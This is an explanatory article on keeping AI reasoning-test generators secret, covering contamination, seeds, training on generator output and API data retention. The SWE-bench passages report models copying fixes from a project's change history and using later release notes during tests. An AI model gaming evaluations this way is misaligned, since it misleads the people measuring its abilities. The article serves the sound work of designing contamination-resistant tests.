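# Private task generators for testing AI reasoning, and how far secrecy can protect them

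## What is a task generator, and which parts of it can be kept secret?

A task generator is a program that writes reasoning problems together with their correct answers. Researchers use generators both to train AI models and to test them. But a developer who can see a test, or the program that generates it, can train a model to pass that test without making it much better at reasoning in general. Some evaluators therefore withhold parts of their generators from the companies whose models they test. The protection this gives depends on which parts stay hidden and what a developer could have done with them.

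### A generator for seating puzzles

One example of a task generator is a program that writes puzzles about four people, Alex, Ben, Cara and Dana, sitting in a row of four seats numbered from left to right. The code holds the rules for building a puzzle. The settings set the number of people and the permitted kinds of clue: "X sits in seat 2", "X does not sit in seat 2", "X sits directly to the left of Y", and "X sits somewhere to the left of Y". The seed is a number that determines the program's random choices.

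Suppose that with seed 1 the program draws the order Cara, Alex, Dana, Ben. This is the answer, and it exists before the problem does. The code then lists every permitted clue that is true of this order and strikes clues out at random, keeping a clue only where its removal would let in a second solution. Three clues might survive:

- Alex sits directly to the left of Dana.
- Cara sits somewhere to the left of Alex.
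- Dana does not sit in seat 4.

Four people can sit in 24 orders. The clue about Alex and Dana leaves six, since the pair can begin in seat 1, 2 or 3 and the other two people can fill the remaining seats in two ways. Cara's position reduces these to three. Dana sits in seat 4 in two of those, so only the original order remains.

Seed 2 might produce the seating order Dana, Ben, Cara, Alex, with the clues that Dana sits in seat 1, Ben sits in seat 2 and Cara does not sit in seat 4. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on teaching language models a classical Indian form of logic, contains the same puzzle with a fourth clue, that Alex does not sit in seat 1. The fourth clue is redundant because Dana is already in seat 1, so the striking-out step would remove it.

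In symbols:

G(settings, seed) = (problem, answer)

The same code with the same settings and seed always returns the same pair. An instance is one concrete puzzle. A task family is all the puzzles that one template in the code can produce, and a working generator usually has many families. The instance distribution is how often the generator produces each family, size and difficulty of puzzle.

The steps above follow the method in *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras et al., 2025), which creates larger logic-grid puzzles by deleting clues and using a solver program to check after each deletion that only one solution remains. *CoVA-SFT* (Wu, Lee et al., 2026) instead starts with no clues and adds them from 18 templates until only one seating fits. *S³IT* (Sun, Yang et al., 2025) seats simulated guests at random and derives each guest's likes and dislikes from the result, which guarantees at least one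 solution but not a unique one.

Settings can include much more than a head count. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses x = G(τ, ℓ, p, c, s) for problems about arguments that new evidence can overturn. Here τ is one of 12 tasks, ℓ is one of 15 structural configurations, p and c are two rules for ranking arguments, and s is the seed. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a public library of over 100 generators, separates settings that change difficulty or structure from those that only change presentation, such as variable names. The 50 generators in *Reasoning Core* (2026) also return a scoring function with each problem, which helps when a problem has several right answers.

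### Why fixed tests go stale

Most tests of AI models are fixed lists of questions. Once a list is public, its questions spread across the web, which developers use as training data. Contamination means that a model's training data includes test problems or close variants of them.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented recent case. It consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each built on a real reported issue and the code change that resolved it. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers then quoted scores on it in their model releases. OpenAI stopped quoting these scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons.

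OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three others, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over 15 turns per problem. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. Leaks can also come from material outside the test. While working on one problem, GPT-5.2 used the release notes of a later version of the software to supply a parameter that the grading tests required but the problem statement never mentioned.

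The other reason was faulty grading. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the full set). The two faults compound each other, because when the grading tests check for something the problem doesn't state, a model that has seen the fix has an advantage over one that only reasons well.

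OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set in June because some models copied the solution from the project's change history during the test. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this kind of cheating, so the evaluator has to keep the answers out of the model's reach while it works.

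Evaluators have tried to counter contamination itself by continually updating the test or by keeping it private, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) lists both remedies. A generator makes updating almost effortless. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the benefit. Even if a training corpus contained 10^12 of a task's 10^15 possible instances, the chance that a fresh instance was already in the corpus would be below 10^12/10^15, or one in a thousand.

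The calculation assumes that the generator draws evenly from a very large space. The four-seat generator has only 24 possible answers, so it would fail at once. The grids of Lin and colleagues, with N houses and M attributes, allow (N!)^M assignments, or about 1.4 × 10^17 for a six-by-six grid. Even with a space that large, a model that has practised on a hundred thousand seating puzzles has a large advantage on a new one it has never seen. Stojanovski and colleagues write that generation eliminates concerns about memorisation because no two instances are identical, but this is nearly right only for exact copies.

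### Four forms of preparation

A developer can prepare a model for a test in four ways, by intention or by accident.

The crudest is memorising instances: particular problems enter the training data with their answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

A developer who has the generator's code can instead run it with new seeds and train a model on as many new instances as they want. Deveci and colleagues did this openly with a small model and raised its success rate on held-out instances from 20.4% to 53.3%.

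Training on lookalike tasks requires no access. A developer who hears that a test contains seating puzzles can write its own seating generator or use a public one. Wu and colleagues built their generator to make training data. A developer may also train on such puzzles with no test in mind, because they are good practice in reasoning.

To select models by score, a developer runs several candidate versions of a model on the test and releases the one that does best. This requires only the scores and involves no training on anything like the test. Part of the winner's lead is luck, and the reported result includes that luck.

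Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that holding out a private test set prevents only what they call direct contamination, where the items themselves reach the training data. It does not prevent their "distributional" type, where the item is new but its template is so common in training that the model can bypass the intended reasoning. Their argument is about sets of items, whereas an evaluator with a generator can withhold the templates too. But the evaluator cannot remove any similar templates already in the training data.

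### What an evaluator can hide

The rows of the table are ordered from least secrecy to most. In each row, the evaluator also hides everything listed in the rows above it, and each cell shows whether that much secrecy blocks the form of preparation named at the top of the column.

| Hidden | Memorising instances | Training on the generator's own output | Training on lookalike tasks | Selecting models by score |
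|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Instances | Only if nobody can regenerate them | No | No | No |
| Seed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Settings and instance distribution | Yes | Slightly | No | No |
| Code for the families | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Format | Yes | Yes | Yes, except by accident | No |
| The test's existence | Yes | Yes | Yes, except by accident | Yes, until a score gets out |

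Hiding only the answers gives most generators little protection. If a generator uses a solver to confirm that each puzzle has one solution, the developer can run the same solver to find the answers. Hiding the answers works better when the generator builds each problem around a chosen answer that is hard to recover, or when people write problems that take an expert days to solve.

Evaluators often hide the instances. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* has a public part, a held-out part and a private part drawn from startups' proprietary code, though people, not a generator, wrote the underlying code. *EA-Graph* (2026), a test of coding agents, does use a generator, and its public release includes the generator's design but not the generated worlds or their answers. Researchers can request those, and each approved copy contains a unique canary string, a piece of text that would identify the leaked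 copy if it turned up in public or in training data.

When the code is public, this secrecy depends on keeping the seed secret. Srivastava and colleagues report that all their evaluations used seed 42, and their software is free to download, so anyone who matches the other settings can in principle generate the same questions. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), the generator is public but the operator keeps the seed secret. The generator takes a public case from electrical engineering and redraws its numbers, such as the weather, the loads and the location of a fault. Outsiders can read how the hidden cases are made without learning what they are. The operator also has to withhold the record of each attempt, because a correct solution reveals the case's answer.

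A seed protects nothing if a developer can guess it. If it lies between 1 and 1,000, the developer can generate all thousand versions of the test and train on every one. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of cooperating AI agents, makes seeds 0 to 2 public and reserves those from 5 upwards. Reserving seeds this way would be weak protection on its own, but the leaderboard also draws new seeds at submission from an undisclosed random state. But according to the documentation, seeds only reduce the memorising of exact values and do not remove "semantic contamination".

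Hiding the settings and the instance distribution forces a developer to guess whether the test uses four seats or twelve, and how many of its puzzles are about seating. But a developer who has the code can cover every case. *ArgGYM* has 12 tasks, 15 configurations and four combinations of ranking rules, 720 cells in all, and a training run can sample from each of them. Covering every cell may not even be necessary, because the gains that Deveci and colleagues measured extended to configurations left out of training.

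An evaluator who withholds both the code for the task families and the instance distribution has a hidden generator, so a developer can no longer produce practice problems from the source. *Witness* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games, comes close to this arrangement. Its 17 private test games have rules that appear in none of its 22 public training games. Both sets use the same game engine and the same harness, which is the software that sets a model's prompts, memory and tools during a test. Developers therefore know what a test game looks like but not its rules.

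How far this hinders lookalike training depends on how unfamiliar the hidden families are. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) uses 20 private families of unpublished games, but the ideas behind them, such as path finding, parity and matching, are familiar to the models. *VideoGameBench* (2025) includes three secret games on a private server, all from genres that the public games already cover, so a developer who prepares broadly for those genres also prepares for the secret games. A seating family is also a poor secret, because the idea is obvious and public generators for it exist.

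To prevent deliberate lookalikes, an evaluator would also have to hide the format, meaning whether the problems are texts, grids or games, and what counts as an answer. Few do, because outsiders want sample problems before they trust a score. ARC Prize, which runs a series of abstract visual puzzle tests, and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, have both published examples. Hiding the format also doesn't prevent accidental similarity, since a model trained on a hundred public families of problems may well have trained on something similar.

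Developers can still select models by their test scores despite these forms of secrecy, because doing so requires no knowledge of the questions. Only concealing the test's existence prevents this, and it stops working once the first score gets out. An unannounced test can still inform the evaluator or a government that commissioned it. An evaluator who wants to publish results has to limit how often developers receive scores and how precise those scores are.

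### After a leak

Test makers have long kept sets of finished problems secret. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) describes this practice as largely effective before large language models, despite some abuse. ARC Prize and FrontierMath still use it, with handmade problems. When one leaks, someone has to write another. OpenAI now favours privately authored tests but calls them resource-intensive.

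While the generator stays hidden, the evaluator can make new problems by changing the seed. The 3,300 generated environments in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), small simulated worlds with a concealed mechanism, cost between one and three cents each at public rates for model use, or less than $100 in total. But they come from only 11 families, and the figure leaves out the work of devising those. Replacing a leaked family means inventing a new rule, writing code that builds and solves problems with it, looking for shortcuts, and matching the old difficulty closely enough that earlier scores remain comparable. This may be getting easier, though it is still far more work than drawing a new seed. The pipeline behind *Witness* produces games with new rules and allows its private set to change periodically.

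A leak also does more damage in a generator, because a stolen template compromises every instance it can produce, while a stolen hand-made problem compromises only itself and perhaps a few similar problems. Each private family in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* has 6 to 12 levels and ten visual styles, which makes 60 to 120 displays. If the rules of one family leaked, all of its displays would lose their value as tests, and adding an eleventh style would not restore it.

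## Why are fresh questions from a published generator not enough?

Generating fresh questions for each test prevents a model from memorising exact copies, but not from practising on the same templates, which anyone can see once the generator is published. Many researchers publish their generators on purpose. They argue that nobody can memorise a question that does not exist until the test begins, so secrecy would reduce openness and gain nothing. However, training experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how far practice on the same templates can raise a score.

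### The case for open generators

BeyondBench, the public test by Srivastava and colleagues, is the most developed example of the open approach. It has 44 tasks in three suites. The 29 Easy tasks include sorting a list and finding its median. The five Medium tasks, with 49 variations, involve finding the next terms of number sequences. The ten Hard tasks, with 68 variations, include Sudoku, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi.

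When a puzzle has several solutions, a solver program lists them all, and the model gets credit for giving any of them. The software also estimates how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an answer needs, and shrinks any problem whose answer would exceed the model's output limit.

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, none newer than 2025. They ran open models on 1,000 instances of each task variation and proprietary models on 100 instances per task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a few of the models.

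| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with tools such as code execution | 97.3 | 81.7 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5, without tools | 88.4 | 61.6 | 50.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the best open model | 93.3 | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5 | 46.2 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6 | 30.3 | 16.4 |

Scores often collapsed as the puzzles grew. Models that solved 80–90% of four-by-four Sudokus solved fewer than 10% of nine-by-nine ones.

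Web search raised GPT-5's score on MATH500, a fixed set of mathematics problems, from 78.2% to 94.6%. It added only about 1.5 points on the Hard suite, whose problems are newly generated. This difference directly supports the case for fresh questions, since it is what one would expect if the answers to the fixed set are online and the answers to the new problems are not.

Another comparison is less convincing. Models that score above 90% on GSM8K, a fixed set of school-level word problems, score only about 50% on generated tasks that the paper calls equivalent. But the accompanying chart compares fixed tests with the Hard suite, so the drop may just mean that Sudoku and graph colouring are harder than school arithmetic.

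The download page by Srivastava and colleagues lists "Zero risk of data contamination" among its features.

### What the collision estimate covers

That claim rests on the collision estimate, the chance of under one in a thousand that a trillion training examples include a given instance. The appendix to the paper by Srivastava and colleagues gives the general formula. If a test has n questions, the training data holds N examples, and a task has M equally likely instances, then

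P(at least one overlap) = 1 − (1 − n/M)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−nN/M)

With N = 10^12 and M = 10^15, a single question has a one in a thousand chance of overlap. With 1,000 questions, nN/M equals 1 and the chance of at least one overlap rises to about 63%. But the expected number of repeated questions is still only about one, which could move the score by a tenth of a percentage point.

The assumption that all instances are equally likely matters more. Real training data contains many copies of popular puzzles and few or none of obscure ones. The appendix therefore replaces n/M with q, the probability that a randomly drawn training example is one of the test questions, and states that q is typically higher than n/M.

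The size of M is also doubtful for some tasks, because the paper counts pairs of settings and seeds, and two seeds can produce the same puzzle. The main text gives more than 10^18 instances for the Tower of Hanoi. An appendix counts "over 288" formulations, including relabelled pegs and different notation, for a generator that always starts with three to eight disks on the same peg. If the true number is close to 288, a test of 1,000 instances has to repeat some puzzles.

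In N-Queens, the solver must place n queens on an n-by-n board so that none attacks another. According to the appendix, the generator writes the question from the board size alone, so every eight-by-eight instance is the same question. The main text mentions optional starting constraints, which would add variety, but even with them it claims only that there are more than 10^12 instances. A trillion training examples could in principle cover a space of that size.

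For other tasks, the estimate holds by a wide margin. The arithmetic problems use lists of at least eight whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and the shortest lists alone allow more than 10^26 combinations. No developer will ever train on a noticeable fraction of those, but a model that learns to add can solve the problems without having seen them.

### One rule for every tower

The Tower of Hanoi is the clearest example of why a large number of instances gives limited protection. The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of disks on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to peg C, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

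One rule solves every such tower. To move n disks from A to C, move the top n − 1 disks to B, the largest disk to C, and then the n − 1 disks from B to C. Moving n − 1 disks takes the same three steps, and so on down to a single disk. For three disks, the moves are A to C, A to B, C to B, A to C, B to A, B to C and A to C.

If T(n) is the minimum number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with n disks, then T(1) = 1 and T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, so T(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take seven moves and eight disks take 255. A generator can rename the pegs and add disks forever without repeating a puzzle, but the same rule solves every one.

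A model that knows the rule can still fail, because it has to keep track of the disks over a long series of moves. GPT-5 solved 34.2% of the Hanoi problems without tools and 78.4% when it could write and run code, which does the tracking for it. On a seven-disk tower, which takes 127 moves, a reasoning model went wrong at move 89 and an ordinary model at move 23. So the task still measures how reliably a model carries out a long procedure.

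Srivastava and colleagues defend their test by defining contamination as memorising exact instances. They regard learning a general method from similar problems as the ability they want to measure. This is a fair defence if the score is only meant to describe performance on towers, Sudokus and the other listed tasks. But people usually read a reasoning score as evidence about problems the model has not practised, so it matters a great deal whether the developer trained the model on the same families of tasks.

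### Training on a generator's output

A published generator can be used for training with almost no changes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a reward. *RLVE* (2025) defines an environment for such training as E = (I, P, R), where I is a text template, P is a problem generator and R is a program that checks answers. A published test generator usually includes all three.

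Srivastava and colleagues trained five open models on 66,000 instances of their own test, generated with seed 123 and split equally among its three suites. They then tested the models on instances generated with seed 42, and assumed that changing the seed ruled out any overlap with the training data. That assumption fails for N-Queens if the question depends only on the board size.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, rose from 36.1% to 57.4% overall after being trained to reproduce correct answers, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o at 57.2%. With reinforcement learning, it scored 56.2%. Both scores were higher than the 53.4% that Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times its size, scored without this training. More than half of the gain came from the first fifth of the training data.

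Qwen2.5-7B improved unevenly, rising from 61.6% to 89.2% on the Easy suite, from 30.3% to 68.4% on Medium, and from 16.4% to 28.6% on Hard. (These three final scores average 62.1%, not the reported overall 57.4%, but the gain is large either way.) Srivastava and colleagues take the Hard result as a sign that the suite resists training, which they attribute to the puzzles' computational difficulty. This explanation doesn't fit the whole suite, because the Tower of Hanoi can be solved with a simple rule. Even on Hard, the trained 7B model scored higher than the untrained Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 26.3%.

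They also compared this with training on a fixed test's own questions, which took Qwen2.5-7B to 99.1% on GSM8K and 97.8% on MATH, a larger set of competition problems. Fresh instances therefore prevent near-perfect scores from memorisation, but they still allow a gain of 21 points, which is enough to reorder most of a leaderboard. Drawing a new seed would not reveal that a model had practised on the generator, because a model that has learned a task family does about equally well on any seed.

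The experiment cannot show whether the models became better at reasoning in general, because every task family in the test was also in the training data. Two other projects tested models on task families outside their training data.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on categories of tasks from their public library, Reasoning Gym, and then tested it on tasks they had left out. For the trained tasks, they show progress only as rising reward curves, which include a bonus for correct formatting. On left-out tasks from the same category, accuracy rose by between 2.0 percentage points (in cognition) and 11.7 (in algebra). In games, it rose from zero to 3.3%, or one or two problems out of 50.

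The effects on other categories ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 29.1. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry scores from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on algebra or games slightly lowered scores on tasks modelled on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles. In a separate run, training on the library's mathematics tasks raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH by 9.7 points, but raised the score of a Llama model of similar size by only 1.1. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error.

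Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) built *SynLogic*, a collection of 35 families of logic puzzle, 33 of them with their own generators. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 33,000 puzzles and Qwen2.5-7B on about 16,000 easier ones. On new puzzles from the same families, the larger model rose from 1.6% to 52.9% and the smaller from 2.8% to 44.4%. Part of the gain came from starting with base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. The ordinary instruction-following versions scored 12.0% and 9.0%.

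A later run by Liu and colleagues gives a better comparison. They trained two copies of the 32B model for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and coding, and the other on mathematics, coding and their puzzles. The table gives both copies' scores on outside tests.

| Outside test | Without puzzles | With puzzles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (varied hard reasoning tasks) | 18.5 | 28.6 | +10.1 |
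| KOR-Bench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules) | 58.6 | 65.0 | +6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.2 | 57.5 | +2.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 34.5 | 35.8 | +1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 | +1.2 |

The two largest gains are on the two tests from which Liu and colleagues took many of their puzzle families. They checked that no training instance was identical to a test question, but this check again rules out only memorised instances. On the three tests that don't share those families, the gains are small enough that they may be partly due to chance. But the copy trained on puzzles spent less of its training on mathematics and coding and still did no worse at either, so it may have learned something generally useful from the puzzles.

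### Broad skill or narrow preparation

Defenders of open generators can argue that practice on many different families of task is a good way to teach reasoning. Stojanovski and colleagues interpret their gains in other categories this way. The collections are also growing quickly. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) describes training on nearly a thousand families of logic task, produced by AI agents rather than by the expert-written scripts that earlier projects relied on. If a model practised on a thousand families and then did well on a new one unlike any of them, it would be odd to call its preparation narrow.

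An experiment could separate skill that carries over from preparation for particular task families. A developer would train one copy of a model on the published families and another copy, for equally long, on other reasoning problems with the same answer format. The developer would then test both copies on new instances of the published families and on new families written after the training ended. Suppose the first copy leads by 40 points on the published families. A 30-point lead on the new families would mean the training built a skill that carries over, while a two-point lead would mean nearly all of the gain was preparation for the published families.

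The second copy is there because a model can gain points just by learning how to present its answers. This may explain some of the largest score gains in Reasoning Gym. A model that scores 0.8% on geometry before training may be failing to give its answers in the expected form, and practice on any category could correct that. Testing the trained model on bigger puzzles would not show whether it can find a different rule. If it practised on towers of up to eight disks and then solves one with ten, it has learned the rule for towers.

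The new families would also have to be new to the model, and public collections overlap. *SAT-RL* (2026), a paper on training models with the help of symbolic solvers, reports that the test set of Enigmata, another collection of puzzle generators, has 1,901 instances in 36 families. At least seven of these families, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and zebra puzzles, are also in the training data of Liu and colleagues. A model trained on one collection and tested on the other would therefore see some of the same families again.

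None of these studies meets all the conditions. Liu and colleagues come closest. The gain they found was several times larger where the test shared families with the training data, which suggests that most of it was preparation. This evidence is weak because a one-point gain can mean different amounts of improvement on different tests. The results also come from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may gain less. In the BeyondBench experiment, the strongest of the five models started at 67.7% and gained 12 points, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 21.

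### What withholding the code adds

An evaluator running such an experiment on other companies' models needs families that those companies have not trained on. This is difficult to ensure with a published generator, because anyone with the code can produce unlimited problems from the same distribution as the test. Srivastava and colleagues say their software can generate and check 10,000 problems per second on a single processor core. At that speed, the 66,000 training instances would take about seven seconds.

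The developer can also copy the test's exact mix of families and difficulty, generate extra problems of the kinds the model gets wrong, and measure the model's progress on new instances without limit. The developer would then know the model's score almost exactly before the official test. All of this is possible even if the evaluator keeps the official seed private, as some do.

Without the code, a developer has to guess which task families are in the test, write a generator for each and estimate how hard to make the problems. Liu and colleagues say they couldn't build training data directly because almost none of the reasoning tests they studied had published generation methods. They wrote 33 generators themselves and still gained up to ten points on tests whose families they had imitated. Sudoku, ciphers and similar tasks are easy to imitate because their rules are common knowledge. If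 the rules were invented, a developer could still train on similar tasks, but it couldn't check them against the real generator to see how close they were.

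## What does a developer learn when a hidden test runs through its API?

An evaluator can keep a generator's code on its own computer, but most leading models run only on machines that their developers or a cloud company control. To test such a model, the evaluator has to send it problems through an API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another over the internet. The developer's servers then handle every test problem and every answer, though the developer never receives the generator itself. How much the developer can learn depends on what it keeps, and the evaluator mostly has to rely on what the developer says about that.

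### The path of one puzzle

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on the seating puzzle about Alex, Ben, Cara and Dana. The generator produces the puzzle and its answer on the evaluator's machine. The harness keeps the answer for scoring and sends the developer's API the puzzle text and a key that identifies the evaluator's account.

Other companies may handle a request before it reaches the model. When a customer asks for processing in the United States or Europe, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt the traffic inside that region. An evaluator can reach Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock or a version that Google manages on its own cloud. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company then processes the data under its own retention rules. Using a reseller can reduce what the developer holds, but it adds another company that could keep a copy.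 Some open models have no API from their maker, and ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* provides for testing these through another public provider. The hosting company then sees the whole test, while the model's maker may see none of it.

Safety systems also process the prompt. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can contain prompts, answers and the results from classifiers, programs that check for signs of misuse. The server may also cache some of the model's internal calculations so that it can process prompts that begin with the same text faster. OpenAI can store these calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours.

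Giving the model tools can leave copies of the test in more places. A model with web search can put part of the puzzle into a query, which the search company and the websites the model visits can log. If the model writes and runs code, the clues may end up in a temporary workspace, whose data Anthropic keeps for up to 30 days. ARC Prize turns web search off because a search could leak its semi-private tasks, the unpublished ones that it sends to developers' APIs. Turning tools off matters little in a test of seating puzzles, but a test of research or coding agents may need them.

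The answer then goes back to the harness, which compares it with the correct one on the evaluator's machine, so the developer doesn't learn the score from this exchange. OpenAI's Responses API, its interface for conversations and agents, stores responses for at least 30 days by default.

### What stays with the evaluator

The developer could have the puzzle, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. It does not have the generator's code, settings or seed, or the correct answer, although a large collection of prompts offers clues to the code and settings.

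The correct answer is the easiest of these to recover. A developer can check all 24 seating orders instantly. For problems that can't be solved by checking every possibility, the model's own answers may serve as an answer key. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, so that run's outputs included correct answers to nearly all of the tasks. OpenAI would not know which few were wrong, but anyone with the prompts could run them several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of possible error.

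This risk grows as models improve. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. In early July 2026, the best model scored 7.8%, and a log of its moves would have been a poor guide to the games. By November, several models scored above 97%, so a log from one of them would be a nearly complete set of walkthroughs.

A captured problem is more useful to a developer if the evaluator will use it again. ARC Prize gives the same hand-made tasks to model after model, so a log of the prompts is a copy of the next test. An evaluator with a generator can use a new seed to make different puzzles for each model. From the old log, the developer then learns only what kinds of puzzle the test contains. Using different puzzles adds a little noise to comparisons between models. If the evaluator reuses one seed to avoid that noise, the log again contains the next test's puzzles.

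### What zero data retention promises

Evaluators try to prevent such logs with a contract. Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to store prompts and outputs after processing a request. OpenAI makes this promise to eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and Anthropic's standard version also rules out storage after the API returns its response. ARC Prize requires such an agreement from every provider whose models it tests.

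A developer's promise not to train on API data is separate from its rules on how long it keeps that data. OpenAI has not trained on data sent to its API since March 1, 2023, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. A developer can therefore keep a test's prompts for 30 days and still be bound not to train on them. Zero data retention gives extra protection because it leaves no copy for an employee to read, an intruder to steal or a court to demand.

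Requesting zero data retention makes an evaluator's traffic easy to recognise, because the evaluator has to identify itself to get the protection. OpenAI grants it only after approving the customer, and Anthropic switches it on separately for each organisation.

The promise also has gaps. The table shows how long the two companies keep data from several of their services.

| Service | Standard terms | Zero data retention |
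|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, prompts and answers in abuse logs | Up to 30 days | Not kept |
| OpenAI, Responses API | At least 30 days | Not kept |
| OpenAI, cached calculations | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| OpenAI, evaluation service | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Anthropic, batches of requests | 29 days | 29 days |
| Anthropic, code execution | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

The last three services fall outside the agreements. An evaluator with thousands of puzzles might well send them as a batch, which would create a stored copy. Using OpenAI's evaluation service could be worse, because an evaluator who uploads the correct answers for automatic grading gives OpenAI the answers as well as the puzzles.

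Such mistakes are easy to miss. OpenAI forces its storage setting off for these customers, even when a request tries to turn it on. But Anthropic tells customers not to rely on its API to block a feature that the agreement doesn't cover. The request may succeed, and the data is then kept under that feature's ordinary retention rules.

Other exceptions depend on the content. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic can store inputs and outputs when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Seating puzzles shouldn't trigger these exceptions, but questions about biology or computer security might.

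OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. An evaluator's agreement may therefore not cover the next model.

### Why an outsider cannot verify deletion

The evaluator sees only the request and the answer, and the answer looks the same whether the server deleted the prompt or saved a copy. An auditor could inspect the provider's systems, but would have to find every place a copy might be, and the evaluator would have to rely on the auditor.

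Later models' scores can provide indirect evidence of a leak. ARC Prize compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks. A model that has practised on the public tasks should score higher on them, so ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models can solve nearly everything in both sets.

An evaluator with a generator could run a cleaner check by drawing two sets of 500 puzzles from the same distribution, sending one set through the API and holding back the other. Some months later, it would test the developer's newer model on both sets. If the model solved about 60% of the unsent puzzles, a score more than roughly six percentage points higher on the sent puzzles would be hard to explain by chance and would suggest that they had entered its training.

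Even this would fail to detect a developer that studied the captured puzzles and wrote a similar generator, because the newer model would improve equally on both sets.

### When the harness preserves reasoning

A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes many requests, since the model needs the result of each move before it can choose the next. A reasoning model works through the problem in private text before each move. If the harness discards that text, the model has to work out the game again before the next move.

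OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) measures the effect on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the harness ARC Prize used at the time, and 38.3% when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation to fit the model's limit. Each request included the previous response's ID, and OpenAI's system restored the earlier reasoning automatically.

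That method can still work under zero data retention if the harness carries the state, since the server can't restore a response it hasn't stored. The API returns the model's state in encrypted form, and the harness sends it back with the next request. Agentpedia, an independent guide for developers, recommends this approach when a test requires zero data retention. OpenAI says its compaction stores nothing when storage is off, and Anthropic's compaction also passes its results back and forth without keeping them.

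ARC Prize now reports scores with a harness that preserves reasoning, and these can be very different from scores with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best semi-private score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that uses OpenAI's own features. It doesn't specify where the saved reasoning was held between requests, but ARC Prize's rule on zero data retention would require the stateless method or something equivalent.

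In the stateless method, the evaluator stores an encrypted package that only the developer's system can decrypt. The package may contain the model's detailed description of a secret game, which the evaluator can't inspect. If the developer keeps its promise, this method adds no lasting copy on the developer's side.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

This reliance on contracts led to an open conflict in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and required all customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The rule also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only approved partners could use. It applied on every cloud platform as well as on Anthropic's own API. If an organisation with a zero-retention agreement sent Fable 5 a request, it got an error message with instructions to turn retention on.

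Anthropic's reason was that some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. A system that checks each request but keeps no record of it may not detect the pattern. Anthropic also wanted to detect espionage and extortion campaigns, and later mentioned criminals who use stolen customer credentials.

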